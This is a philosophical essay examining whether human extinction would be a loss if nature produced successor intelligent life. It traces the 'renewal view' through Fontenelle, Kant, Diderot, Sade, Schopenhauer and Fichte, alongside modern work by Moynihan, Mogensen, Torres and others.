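# Does Human Extinction Matter if Nature Renews Itself?

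## The renewal view and the case against it

Human extinction is the end of the human species, with no descendants of any kind. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed all living people would be terrible for them, but philosophers disagree about whether humanity's absence afterwards would be a further loss. Some say that nature, which produced thinking beings once and constantly makes new life out of dead matter, will eventually produce something to take humanity's place. Others reply that a lost future never comes back, whatever follows it. Taken alone, Johann Gottlieb Fichte's sentence "All death in nature is birth" seems to support the first view.

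The first position, which this report calls the renewal view, is that human extinction is no real loss because nature will produce something that takes humanity's place. This view was once close to common sense. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to the eighteenth century and holds that people before then assumed that humans, or something of equal worth, would re-emerge. He thinks this assumption was a mistake. He argues that values come from the activity of creatures who hold them, so nothing in nature guarantees that values will return once such creatures are gone.

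### The argument in three premises

The view is easier to test when set out as an argument.

1. *Return*: intelligent life will arise again after human extinction, or exists elsewhere.
2. *Replacement*: what arises later, or exists elsewhere, makes good what was lost.
3. *Scale*: the right standpoint for judging the loss is that of the whole universe, where it is negligible.

Therefore human extinction does not matter.

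The return premise is a factual claim, the replacement premise is a claim about value, and the renewal view needs both. Suppose intelligent life does return in fifty million years, but as a species of jailers and prisoners whose lives are almost all misery. Nobody would say that this compensated for our extinction. If instead any second civilisation would be as good as ours but none ever arises, nothing makes up for the loss either.

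The scale premise requires neither of the other two. Even if nothing ever follows humanity and nothing could have made up for its loss, someone who takes a distant enough view can still be indifferent. The Marquis de Sade took such a view in 1795, in a passage quoted in Moynihan's *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*. He pictured human pride dashed by the discovery that, with the whole species gone, the stars keep moving exactly as before. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* opens with a plain modern version, arguing that all things end, including the human species, and that this won't matter from the perspective of the universe, "and so it also shouldn't matter to us now". This argument relies heavily on the inference from the universe's perspective to ours.

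That essay also shows how easily the premises can be confused. It later answers the worry that value would vanish with us by pointing to other sentient life, on Earth and probably elsewhere, and adds that sunlight matters to plants and will continue to. This is a return premise of the "exists elsewhere" kind, combined with a very weak replacement premise. The fact that sunlight matters to a fern falls far short of making up for the loss of a civilisation, and the essay itself grants that humans are unusually active and sophisticated valuers. If a civilisation in another galaxy exists whether or not humanity survives, it may be a comfort, but it does not replace ours, because our extinction would still reduce the number of civilisations from two to one.

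Much also depends on what counts as extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes in Salon (2023) between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. In these terms, the renewal view depends on the chance that terminal extinction would not be final. Here, though, "successor" means only an intelligent species or civilisation, on Earth or elsewhere, that flourishes after humanity ends and does not descend from it. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, derived long before from scans of human beings and still psychologically much like us. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. One could welcome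 it as humanity's continuation and still think that a civilisation of unrelated creatures, arising after we had vanished, would not replace anything that was lost.

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, and that this depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values reason or moral agency wherever it occurs will find the replacement premise easier to accept than someone who values the human species and its particular history.

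### What the renewal view is not

Of the views that the renewal view gets mistaken for, nihilism is the closest. Guy Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* (2016) describes the nihilist's vision as a universe devoid of value, in which even the grandest achievements seem worthless. A nihilist doesn't need the replacement premise, because on that view there was never anything of value to replace. The confusion comes from the scale premise, since "it won't matter to the universe" sounds so much like "nothing matters". Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) argues that the two are distinct, because worries about our smallness in a vast universe do not express doubts about whether there are values at all. Kahane also points out that if nihilism is true without qualification, it cannot be true that we *should* go on as before, because there is nothing that we should do. A believer in renewal, by contrast,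 can go on as before and think that friendship and medicine matter a great deal, while denying that the end of the species would be a loss.

Antinatalism, the view that it is always or usually wrong to have children, can lead people to welcome extinction for quite different reasons. In *Better Never to Have Been*, David Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were born. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, his main argument rests on an asymmetry: the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore escapes the pain, which is good, and misses the pleasure, which is not bad, so never existing is better. One judgement Benatar offers in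 support bears directly on extinction: we are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but we do not grieve that some faraway planet is uninhabited.

Critics have attacked the asymmetry. Thaddeus Metz suggests that absent pain is merely not bad, just as absent pleasure is merely not good, which restores the symmetry and removes the advantage of never existing. Elizabeth Harman objects that when there is no person to be spared pain, its absence can be good only impersonally, while Benatar's conclusion needs it to be good for someone. Even if these objections fail, Benatar's argument does not support the renewal view, because he applies it to all sentient beings. If he is right, the return of intelligent life would be bad, and it would be better for extinction to be permanent.

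The Epicurean argument is harder to keep separate from the renewal view because people often offer the two together. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus reasons that good and evil require awareness and that death ends all awareness. Death is therefore nothing to us, since it has not come while we exist and we do not exist once it has come. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* extends this to the species and argues that a species has even less to lose than a person, because it is a unit of classification with no integrated psychology and no life projects to interrupt. If the argument works, it also applies to final extinction, without any appeal to the size of the universe. But it does not support the replacement premise, because it implies that there is nothing to replace.

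The usual answer to Epicurus is that death harms us by depriving us. In the standard version that Toby Handfield gives in *A good exit*, death is a net harm if we would have enjoyed enough benefits had we not died, and this is bad for us whether or not we are around to notice. He then asks what the corresponding comparison is for a species. It has to be with going extinct later, not with existing for ever, because the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life.

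Even with that adjustment, the answer fits a species less well than a person. Someone who dies at thirty loses the next forty years, but the people who would have been born after an extinction never exist, so we can't say that any of them were deprived. Most of those who see a great loss here accept this and say that the world would be worse, though not for any particular person. Others, not only Epicureans, doubt that anything can be bad in that way.

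### The loss in dispute

In Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, Torres separates two things that people usually lump together when they talk about extinction. Going Extinct is the process, with whatever pain and death it involves, and Being Extinct is the state that follows. The renewal view is about Being Extinct, so someone can hold it without claiming that a future intelligent species would make a nuclear war acceptable to the people dying in it.

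Handfield uses two examples to show that our reasons to help people are independent of any reason to preserve the species. The first is runaway climate change that ends in famine, war and the collapse of civilisation. We have strong reason to spare people this, and that reason would be just as strong if the species were sure to survive. The second is the last human being alive. Prolonging her life might be good for her, and it would also prolong the existence of the species, but only incidentally. We would have the same reason to help her if a billion other people were alive.

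Mogensen points out that even if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time, so the deaths alone cannot set extinction apart. The difference seems to be that ordinarily other people survive the dead. Derek Parfit isolates the same difference by comparing a war that kills nearly everyone with a war that kills everyone. A gentler case, in which nobody is killed, isolates it further. Everyone freely decides against having children, and the last generation dies old, comfortable and well looked after by machines. The two parties still disagree about this case.

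Extinction would also harm living people by depriving them of successors. Handfield, drawing on James Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, argues that much of what people do succeeds only if later people carry it on, so the last generations would see their projects cut short. Lenman compares this to the feeling of someone who had planned on having children and discovers that they cannot. Handfield thinks this harm is the most powerful sort of reason for prolonging the species, and he concludes that extinction would be very bad for those generations but need not be an utter catastrophe for the world. His position is moderate, but it gives the renewal view little help, because people whose projects were cut short would take little comfort in the arrival of strangers ten million years later.

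To measure what would be lost, we also have to decide what would otherwise have happened. Mogensen borrows a case from the literature on death, in which a bus kills a young woman who absentmindedly steps off the kerb. If we compare her death with the nearest alternative, in which the bus only injures her and she dies some weeks later, her death hardly looks like a misfortune. The sensible comparison is with a life in which the accident never happened. Mogensen recommends treating extinction the same way, by removing its cause as completely as possible, keeping as much as possible of the history before it, and asking how things would have gone. The loss is then everything humanity would have done and experienced, both good and bad.

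### Expected value and three kinds of caution

Nobody knows how that future would have gone, or whether a successor would appear, so both sides are comparing uncertain outcomes. The standard way to do this is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity's future is worth 100 and extinction with no successor is worth 0. If there is an even chance of a successor whose future would also be worth 100, the expected value after extinction is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, half the value of humanity's future. If the successor's future would be worth only 50, the expected value drops to 25.

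Let *V* be the value of humanity's future, *p* the probability of a successor, and *r* the share of *V* that the successor would replace. If a successor comes only when humanity has gone, the expected loss is *V* × (1 − *pr*). Even with *p* and *r* both at 0.9, which is generous, the expected loss is 19 per cent of *V*. The loss disappears only if *pr* reaches 1. This requires either that renewal is certain and complete, or that the successor is better than we are by enough to offset the chance that it never comes.

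Attitudes to risk begin to matter with that last possibility. Suppose that survival is certain to be worth 100, and that extinction has an even chance of leading to a successor worth 200 or to nothing. The expected values are equal, but most people would still not trade survival for the gamble. Their reluctance is usually called "risk aversion", a term that covers three different things.

Someone making this choice may value each additional unit of good less than the one before. If the first hundred units count for 100 and the second hundred for only 60, the splendid successor counts for 160 and an even chance of it for 80, which is less than 100. This person uses the probabilities as given and is cautious only because additional units count for less.

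Another chooser counts every unit in full but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows. One way to do this is to start from the value of the worst outcome and weight each possible improvement by the square of its probability. An even chance of 200 then gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half, so the gamble is worth 50.

The remaining kind of caution comes from doubt about the probabilities. Nobody has a good reason to put the chance of a successor at 50%; perhaps we can say only that it lies between 5% and 95%. A cautious chooser might then plan for the low end, where the gamble is worth 10. Decision theorists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Mogensen mentions it but sets it aside, and uses a single probability for each outcome throughout.

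All three choosers prefer survival in these examples, partly because the examples leave out its risks. Mogensen notes that without humans there is a limit to how badly things can go on Earth, because in one or two billion years the brightening sun will boil away the seas and suffering here will end. With humans, suffering could spread much further and last much longer. If survival is also a gamble, with a four-in-five chance of a future worth 175 and a one-in-five chance of a future worth −200, its expected value is still 100. But for the chooser who squares the probability of doing better, it is now worth −200 + 0.64 × 375 = 40, so the gamble on a successor, at 50, looks slightly better, at least if no successor's future could go as badly as ours.

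## Renewal arguments from Fontenelle to Schopenhauer

For most of Western history, people who believed that nature replaces what it loses relied on a picture of the world whose central idea was that every genuine possibility becomes actual at some time or place. This idea had no settled name until Arthur Lovejoy called it the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936).

Lovejoy found the idea of plenitude in Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman builds the world as a copy of an eternal model. After making the immortal beings, the craftsman has lesser gods make the mortal ones, because the universe would be faulty if it did not contain every kind of living creature. Lovejoy also used the name for several later ideas, including the idea that the world is better the more things it contains. Plenitude has therefore always combined a belief about what exists with a belief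 that it is good for all of it to exist.

### From plenitude to the return of lost kinds

The principle of plenitude holds that every possible kind of creature exists at some time. Without a further premise, this does not rule out the permanent loss of a kind, though it seems to. Humans exist now, so the principle would still be true if they died out tomorrow and never came back.

One added premise is that every kind of being must exist at all times. The eighteenth-century optimists argued that the world as a whole could not be better, and Lovejoy compares the world as they saw it to a fixed set of pigeon-holes that must all be occupied. On that view, if humans disappeared from the Earth, there would have to be humans somewhere else.

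The other addition treats the return of a lost kind as a possibility in its own right. Humans could live again after going extinct without contradiction, so if every genuine possibility becomes actual, this one will too. Moynihan describes the older belief as holding that nothing could leave existence permanently, because the possibility of its return was bound to come true. But humans could also stay extinct forever without contradiction, and the two outcomes cannot both happen. A believer can reply that permanent absence is not a genuine possibility, but that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

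Nietzsche later tried to get a similar result from physics. In a note that Moynihan quotes, he reasoned that a world with a definite quantity of force and a definite number of centres of force has a limited number of combinations, and that in infinite time it must go through all of them infinitely often. But an endless process can also settle into a single state, or keep repeating a few states without ever reaching the rest.

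Plenitude also makes the replacement premise seem natural. Edmund Law, an eighteenth-century theologian and bishop, reasoned that nobody could rise to a higher place in the scale of beings until someone above had fallen and left that place empty. Lovejoy calls this consequence morally monstrous, but it shows that the optimists valued having every place filled. If the world's perfection consists in this, it doesn't matter which being fills a place, and human extinction is no loss once something else fills the human one.

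Historians disagree about how widely the principle of plenitude was accepted. Moynihan says that Aristotle, like Lucretius, was convinced that nothing could truly go extinct. Lovejoy, however, quotes a passage from the *Metaphysics* in which Aristotle rejects plenitude, saying that what is possible need not exist in actuality. Both can be right, because Aristotle had other grounds for thinking that species are eternal, so the belief that kinds are permanent did not depend on plenitude alone.

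### Suns, worlds and bipeds

One of Moynihan's best examples of the belief in return comes from Bernard de Fontenelle, a French populariser of astronomy. In the 1680s Fontenelle claimed that no species can "totally perish", and Moynihan takes him to mean that every species will eventually come back to populate some new world. Fontenelle makes the claim in a series of evening conversations between a philosopher and a marchioness. The philosopher tells her that suns can go out, and that everything living on their planets then dies. She is horrified, but reasons that new stars must appear as old ones vanish, since otherwise their species could not continue. He agrees that there is no need to fear for the species.

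The species they are discussing is the stars. The philosopher suggests that scattered matter may gather again and form a new sun with new worlds around it, and he compares this to the way nature produces and destroys plants and animals. He has argued throughout that planets have inhabitants, so the new worlds would presumably have them too, but he does not say that these inhabitants would be human. Moynihan's reading therefore goes further than the passage. The marchioness has got over her horror by the end of the conversation, but she is an onlooker, and nobody asks how the people whose sun is going out would see it.

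Fontenelle's philosopher admits that all this is conjecture. He also tells a story about hasty conclusions, in which flowers that live for a day keep records of their gardener. Over thousands of generations they have known only the same man, so they conclude that he cannot die. Fontenelle is mocking the ancients, who thought the heavens never change because they had never seen them change. Anyone who concludes that every loss will be made good because they have seen many made good makes the same mistake.

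Immanuel Kant supplied a physical mechanism in his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* of 1755, most of which appears in English in *Kant's Cosmogony* (1900). In his account, attraction and repulsion gathered scattered matter into suns and planets. The process began near a centre and is still spreading outwards. Worlds near the centre formed first and wear out first, so the finished part of the universe lies between ruins and unformed matter. Kant thought that a finished world probably lasts longer than it takes to form, so the finished part keeps growing despite the losses.

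Kant also thought that a ruined system could form again in the same place. In his account, when the planets lose their motion they fall into their sun, and the new fuel makes it burn so violently that it scatters all this matter back over the space it once occupied. Attraction and repulsion then begin again. He called this the phoenix of nature, which burns itself only to rise again from its ashes.

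Kant took comfort in nature's power to renew itself. A single cold day kills countless flowers and insects, and hardly anyone misses them. He thought humans were no exception, because nature is as inexhaustible in producing the most excellent creatures as in producing the most trivial. Plagues, earthquakes and floods wipe out whole peoples, yet nature seems undamaged. He concluded that we should not lament the end of a world "as a real loss of Nature", and should even learn to regard such catastrophes "with a sort of complacency".

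The words "of Nature" limit Kant's conclusion. His argument shows at most that nature's productive power survives the end of a world. A potter who can always make another bowl has lost none of her skill when one breaks, but the bowl may still have been worth keeping. Similarly, the end of a world could be a great loss to its inhabitants, and could destroy something valuable that no later world will contain.

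The analogy with flowers is weak too. Flowers come back after a frost because seeds and other plants of the same kind have survived it, but after human extinction no humans would be left to reproduce. Kant explains how the laws of attraction and repulsion could make new planets, but not how they would make new people. Thomson (2022) notes in *From Cosmogenesis to Naturphilosophie* that Kant said his system rested on analogies and harmonies and that nobody could demand mathematical certainty of it. Thomson reads the chapter as metaphysics, because no observation could confirm an infinite series of worlds. If he is right, Kant's phoenix is a poor basis for a factual prediction that intelligent life will return.

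Kant's complacency also rests on two ideas that a modern defender of renewal may not share. The first is that it is fitting for a world to end once it has exhausted all the variety its structure allows and become superfluous. This doesn't help with an extinction that comes before humanity has done most of what it could do. The second is that the soul is immortal. After describing the phoenix, Kant admits that such a transitory spectacle cannot satisfy the soul, and he turns to God and to the soul's survival through all these changes. He therefore believes that human persons would outlive the human species on Earth. Without immortality, he has no answer to the dissatisfaction he describes.

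According to Moynihan, Denis Diderot held that if our species were annihilated, nature would run its course again and, after several hundred million years of "I-don't-know-whats", the two-legged animal called man would reappear. On this view, human extinction could never be permanent. This is the strongest form of the return premise in any of these writers, and the least supported. Diderot would have to know something about the "I-don't-know-whats" to be confident that they lead to humans and not to some other animal. Even if they did lead to humans, the new humans would have none of our history.

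### Sade's inference from nature to crime

The Marquis de Sade turned the comforting thought that nature renews itself into an argument for human extinction. In *La philosophie dans le boudoir* (1795), he pictured the stars moving on unchanged after our extinction and added that extinguishing the human race would do nature a service. A few years later, in *Juliette*, he called the propagation of the species the foulest of all crimes. Both books are fiction and their characters make the arguments, so it isn't certain how much of this Sade believed. Moynihan nevertheless credits him with the first explicit statement that total human extinction would be desirable.

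Sade reasoned that destruction is one of the chief laws of nature, so nothing that destroys can be criminal. The full argument has an extra premise.

1. Destruction is a law of nature.
2. No act that accords with a law of nature is a crime.
3. Exterminating humanity is an act of destruction, so it accords with a law of nature.

Therefore exterminating humanity is not a crime.

David Hume had complained more than fifty years earlier, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, that moralists pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Sade's second premise, that a person may do what nature does, makes that step. Hume's point shows that no number of examples of natural destruction, such as extinctions and earthquakes, could establish this premise, though it does not show that the premise is false.

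Sade and his opponents both judged acts by whether they accorded with nature. He was attacking the French monarchy's policy of encouraging large families and an old tradition that condemned sex without procreation as contrary to nature. The tradition appealed to nature's creative side, whereas Sade appealed to its destructive side. But if following a law of nature excuses an act, the argument excuses having children as readily as killing everyone, since creation is as much a law of nature as destruction, and Sade could not then call propagation a crime.

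John Stuart Mill attacked the premise in his essay "Nature", published in 1874, after his death. He distinguished two meanings of the word. In one, nature is everything that happens and its causes, including whatever people do. Nobody can break a law of nature in this sense, so the advice to follow nature is empty. A murderer follows nature, but so do the doctor who tries to save the victim and the judge who sends the murderer to prison. Sade's second premise would then imply that nothing is a crime, and it would give nobody a reason to prefer extinction to survival.

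"Nature" can also mean what happens without human intervention. In this sense, a deliberate extermination is not a work of nature, although it may imitate one. Mill thought imitating nature would be irrational, because every useful human action changes what would otherwise have happened. We drain marshes, put up lightning rods and treat infections. He also thought it would be immoral, because every day nature does most of the things for which we hang or imprison people.

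The dilemma leaves Sade without a usable premise, and it limits what anyone can infer from renewal. Even if nature replaced every species it destroys, we would still have to ask whether the replacement made up for the loss and whether we were permitted to cause the loss. Similarly, the birth of other children does not settle whether a doctor should treat a sick child. Kant avoided Sade's mistake, because he recommended an attitude towards the eventual end of worlds, which nobody can prevent, and did not suggest that we may cause it.

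Sade was not consistent about nature's attitude either. He writes in one passage that nature would not notice if humanity disappeared, and in another that our disappearance would do nature a service, which is impossible if nature is indifferent.

### Whether Sade escaped plenitude

Moynihan uses this confusion to support a thesis about the subject's history. In his account, the old assumption that humanity would re-emerge came from plenitude, and it made human extinction unthinkable. Moynihan argues that Sade, who described nature as wasteful and cruel, inverted this view rather than breaking with it, because calling nature wasteful is just as moralistic as calling it prudent. Believers in plenitude thought that whatever exists is just, while Sade lost faith in nature's justice and took its injustice as a guide to how to act.

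This part of the thesis is persuasive. If nature has no purposes, we can't learn from it whether to preserve humanity, but that doesn't mean we should destroy humanity. Sade could think so only because he still looked to nature for guidance on how to act. Moynihan's own view, that values come from the creatures who hold them, draws on Kant's later work and on Fichte.

Moynihan also claims that Sade believed in return. He cites a passage in which Sade says that our extinction would give back to nature the creative power she had entrusted to us, and that she would use it for new constructions. This is a renewal argument, but the quoted words do not say that the new constructions would be human, or even intelligent. Moynihan adds his own argument for that. If destruction is the highest law, he reasons, there must always be someone to destroy, so Sade needed an endless supply of victims. A consistent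 Sadean could reject this argument, since he might want to destroy everything and accept that the destruction would then stop. Sade believed that something would come after us, but there is little evidence that he expected anything like Diderot's returning biped.

Educated people could conceive of the permanent loss of a species before Sade wrote, so "unthinkable" is also rather strong for the eighteenth century. Sade appealed to the naturalist Georges Buffon, who had counted several species as already lost. Voltaire, as Lovejoy reports, argued that some species had disappeared, others were disappearing, and races of men had probably vanished as well. If everyone had imitated the English, Voltaire wrote, there would be no wolves left on Earth. Samuel Johnson went further and argued that there are gaps between the ranks of beings, and that any rank could disappear into them without inconvenience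 to its neighbours. Lovejoy thinks these criticisms had little effect at the time, and most of their readers may have continued to believe in a full universe.

### What the fossils changed

Georges Cuvier, who worked in Paris from the 1790s, gave the critics much better evidence. By comparing fossil bones with the skeletons of living animals, he showed that mammoths and other large beasts belonged to extinct species. Such large animals were unlikely to be still alive in some unexplored region. Their extinction conflicted with the version of plenitude in which every kind must exist at all times, unless they lived somewhere other than Earth.

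A believer in renewal could still say the mammoth would come back one day. No fossil can disprove that, because fossils are evidence only about the past. But naturalists of the time saw abrupt breaks between layers of rock, found different animals in each layer, and interpreted the layers as a series of separate worlds. If lost kinds regularly returned, one would expect to find some of the old animals again in higher layers.

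In a passage Moynihan quotes, Cuvier concluded more radically that nature had changed course and that none of the causes now at work would be enough to produce its former works. This challenged the assumption behind both Kant's phoenix and Diderot's biped that the same laws would keep operating and eventually produce the same results. If the causes that made a species have stopped operating, there's no reason to expect it to return, however long one waits.

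Later geologists rejected the idea that the laws of nature had changed, so Cuvier's argument no longer holds in its original form, but the evidence of extinction remains. After Cuvier, anyone who expected a lost species to return had to explain how, not just say that nature never leaves a gap. Modern estimates of the chance that intelligence would arise again are attempts to do this for one trait.

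### Schopenhauer and the futility of dying out

Arthur Schopenhauer knew about these earlier worlds and argued that they had ended because they were even worse than ours and could not continue. He concluded that our world, being just good enough to continue, is the worst possible one. He thought that existence was mostly suffering and that it would be kind to spare coming generations the burden of it. Moynihan (2020), in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, considers him probably the first person to advocate human extinction purely to end suffering. Saint Augustine had also suggested that people stop having children, but he hoped to bring on the Last Judgement and the eternal joy that would follow.

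Schopenhauer also wrote that after thousands of years of death and decay nothing has been lost, not an atom of matter and still less the inner being that appears to us as nature. He means that nothing returns because what matters never went away, which differs from Kant's view even though it sounds similar. This claim is much weaker than the renewal view requires, because neither matter nor the inner being of the world, which Schopenhauer called the will, is a successor. Both would survive in a universe without thinking creatures.

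Moynihan sees a contradiction here. If the inner being of the world is indestructible and always produces suffering, then there will always be someone to suffer, and human extinction achieves nothing. Schopenhauer could have answered in two ways. He believed the external world exists only for a conscious subject, so he expected the less conscious animals to vanish along with human minds. He also distinguished dying from renouncing. Ordinary death destroys an individual and leaves the will as it was, but people who give up all striving, including the desire for children, end the will in themselves. His remark that nothing has been lost is about ordinary death, and his hope that humanity will die out is about renunciation, so the two are consistent if one accepts the distinction.

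The first answer is the weaker one. Moynihan points out that if there are self-conscious beings on other planets, the world would continue to exist for them and their suffering would go on without us. Schopenhauer's follower Eduard von Hartmann made a related objection in 1869. He was convinced that another self-conscious species would evolve on Earth after a few aeons and that the misery would start again. Hartmann accepted the return premise about as firmly as Diderot did, but it made human extinction seem futile to him rather than harmless or welcome. He concluded that intelligent beings had a duty to abolish the universe. He also noted how strict the conditions for a habitable planet are, and feared that the duty might fall on humans alone.

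## What Fichte meant by "All death in nature is birth"

Almost seventy years before Hartmann, Fichte also assigned intelligent beings a duty towards the whole of nature. In *The Vocation of Man* (1800), he wrote that they must bring it under the control of reason. "All death in nature is birth" comes just before the end of that book and concludes an argument that starts by rejecting endless renewal as worthless. Out of context, the line can sound like support for the renewal view, similar to Kant's image of the phoenix.

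Fichte wrote the book for general readers at a difficult time. In 1798 he had published an essay identifying God with the moral order of the world, which led to charges of atheism, and he left Jena the following summer. The book's "I" is a character, not Fichte himself, and Fichte wants readers to work through the character's reasoning for themselves.

In Book I, "Doubt", the narrator sees nature as a single chain of causes, in which various powers pass through every form they can take. This is close to the principle of plenitude. But he is also a link in the chain, so nature acts through him and he never does anything himself, which he finds unbearable. Book II, "Knowledge", frees him from nature by arguing that he knows only the contents of his own mind, but this reduces everything, including himself, to a dream. He finds a way out in Book III, "Faith", which here means a decision to accept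 the ordinary view of the world because nobody can do their duty without it.

### From the monster to the higher life

Fichte holds that conscience tells each of us what to do. Nobody can act without aiming at some result, so the command gives us an end as well as an action. He then makes a much bolder claim: "The law itself is my guarantee for the certain attainment of this end."

The end has to be something better than life as it is. The narrator asks whether he eats and drinks only to be hungry again, and has children only so that they can do the same and die. Such a world would be a "monster continually devouring itself" to bring itself forth again. He insists that something must endure that "cannot come anew, having once become such as it is". This is nearly the opposite of the renewal view. The return of Diderot's two-legged animal would be a good example of the repetition Fichte finds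 pointless.

Nature and other people are both obstacles. Floods, storms, volcanoes and epidemics destroy in moments what people took years to build. Fichte replies that no work to extend the power of reason "can ever be wholly lost", and that the disasters are coming to an end. He takes them to be the last convulsions of a planet still forming. In his view, each outburst uses up the force behind it and nothing can renew that force, so nature will eventually become regular enough for science to predict and control.

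He considers human beings more dangerous than nature, because they fight wars and oppress one another, but he predicts that this evil too will exhaust itself. Rulers will keep extending their privileges until their subjects, in despair, overthrow them and set up a state of equals. Such a state has no motive for wars of plunder, because an equal share of the loot would not be worth the trouble to anyone. It also has a reason to free its neighbours, because living next door to a despot is dangerous. In this way freedom and peace gradually spread over the whole world.

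Fichte calls this the purpose of earthly life and says that "it shall, it must be realized". Otherwise, he thinks, human life would be a show put on for some malignant spirit, who gave people a longing they can never satisfy and enjoys watching them try.

He then asks what people would do once they had achieved it. They could only keep things as they were, die, and leave descendants to do the same. Earlier generations would all have worked towards a final one that had no purpose beyond itself. In that case, the human race might as well have "remained in the womb of chaos". He concludes that existence is for the sake of reason, not the other way round.

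A merely earthly goal would also make good intentions unnecessary. They often fail, while greed and cruelty sometimes bring improvements, and well-made machines would achieve such a goal better than free people. Yet conscience commands us to will the good, and Fichte thinks it cannot command anything pointless. He concludes that there must be another world, beyond the senses, where a good will has effects simply by being good.

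Vater (2013), in *Erkenntnis and Interesse*, reconstructs this argument in three steps. First, conscience commands lawful willing for its own sake. Second, this command is the source of everything rational in me, including my freedom. Third, it is therefore reasonable to believe in an eternal world where my efforts to improve succeed. Vater adds that a follower of Kant can disagree with someone who explains morality by its usefulness or by evolution, but cannot refute them. Anyone who rejects the first step can therefore reject the rest.

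Fichte calls the law of this other world an Infinite Will, which connects all finite minds and ensures that no good intention is wasted. Once the narrator believes in it, he sees nature as constant progress along an endless line, and no longer as the monster. The sun and stars return, but never quite as they were, because life has advanced in the meantime.

Fichte opens the next paragraph with "All Death in Nature is Birth", by which he means that what looks like destruction is life struggling towards a better form. The narrator reasons that his own death must be like this too, because nature exists only for rational beings and so cannot annihilate them. What other people see as his death is his birth into the higher life.

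### What this implies about extinction

Fichte is writing about the deaths of individuals. He imagines someone leaving "this earthly brotherhood" and arriving in the other world, where the inhabitants rejoice as we do over a newborn child, while friends on Earth mourn. He does not discuss the deaths of the last human beings. The thought could be extended to them, since it doesn't require mourners, and extinction would then not end anyone's existence. But that is a doctrine of immortality, and it supports neither the return premise nor the replacement premise, because the same persons go on living and no new species takes their place.

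Fichte's guarantee of progress seems to rule out premature extinction. Writing about peoples he calls savages, he says that no race could have all the capacities of perfect humanity and yet "be destined never to develope these capacities". He infers that they must be the ancestors of more civilised generations. The principle applies at least as strongly to the whole species. If humanity died out next century, still at war and with many of its capacities undeveloped, we would never have achieved the purpose that "must be realized". Fichte is committed to the view that extinction cannot happen, because it would make a farce of human life, whereas defenders of renewal think that it could happen and would not matter.

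Fichte's argument doesn't rule out human extinction after humanity has reached its earthly goal, however. He also ties the goal to the existence of "a race of reasonable beings", but taking this to include a later species that reaches it in our place is a strained reading. He writes throughout about our race and "our destined dwelling-place", and in his account of progress, culture passes from one human nation to the next.

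### Passages that point the other way

Some passages seem to make humanity expendable. Fichte writes that humanity "in itself has not the slightest worth" and that only virtue has worth in itself. Shortly afterwards the narrator cares only about the progress of reason and morality, and thinks it doesn't matter whether he or someone else advances it. If so, a virtuous successor might do as well as we would, as the replacement premise requires.

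The context weakens both remarks. In the first, Fichte says the narrator should develop all his human capacities so that virtue can appear in him in its fullest form. "Humanity" here means one person's capacities, and humans may still be extremely valuable because they can be virtuous. In the second, Fichte wants to rid the narrator of vanity, and the someone else he mentions is another person in the same community. A scientist can be glad that a rival found a cure first and still care whether anyone finds it, so that scientist would take no comfort in fifty million years with nobody looking.

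Fichte did not think that being an instrument of reason made a person disposable either. According to Ethics of Suicide's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte*, an introduction to extracts from his 1798 ethics, he regarded each person as a tool of the moral law and concluded that everyone has a duty to stay alive. A person can carry out the law only while living, and for the same reason we have a duty to try to save others. If this applies to everyone at once, it amounts to a duty to prevent extinction. We would still have that duty if rational beings lived on other planets, just as I have a duty to preserve myself even though other people exist.

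In a more difficult passage, the narrator imagines that virtue seems to have vanished and everything has become worse. This would not disturb him, because he believes that whatever happens belongs to a good plan. Someone who really believed this could contemplate extinction with complete calm. But the narrator adds that he would still know what he had to do next, so his calm does not excuse him from trying to prevent the worst, let alone permit him, as Sade would, to bring it about.

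Even so, the earlier and later parts of Book III do not fit together well. Fichte first says that human life would be a farce if its earthly purpose failed. He later says that a good will has effects in the higher world even if it never advances the good cause "a single hair's-breadth" on Earth, which implies that earthly failure would not make life pointless. Readers who take this as his final view have some reason to think he would not count extinction as an ultimate loss. But that reason depends on faith in another world, not on what nature produces next.

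### The argument without the higher world

Few people now believe in both idealism and an Infinite Will, and scholars disagree about how literally Fichte meant the Will. Dryden, in *Evil and Moral Responsibility in The Vocation of Man*, draws on interpreters who take "God" in the book to be only a name for the moral order, and she reads the religious language as pointing to work that the human species must do. Vater thinks that by 1800 Fichte also needed a divine will that unites all finite ones, though Vater finds its involvement in human affairs far from clear. The disagreement matters for extinction because, if God is only the moral order that people create by acting well, nothing protects them from an asteroid, and Fichte's guarantee is only a hope.

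The claim about disasters fails on either reading. Dryden observes that Fichte gives no argument for it, and that he had called the struggle with nature "a war that can never end" in earlier lectures. She cites the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which disrupted flights for weeks, as evidence that nature still surprises us. Fichte was wrong to think that nothing renews the force behind a disaster. An earthquake releases strain in the rock, but the movement of the Earth's plates builds it up again, and the planet's internal heat will keep volcanoes erupting for a very long time. Some eruptions may be large enough to threaten our species. Moynihan mentions a proposal that one about 75,000 years ago reduced early humans to as few as 1,000 breeding pairs.

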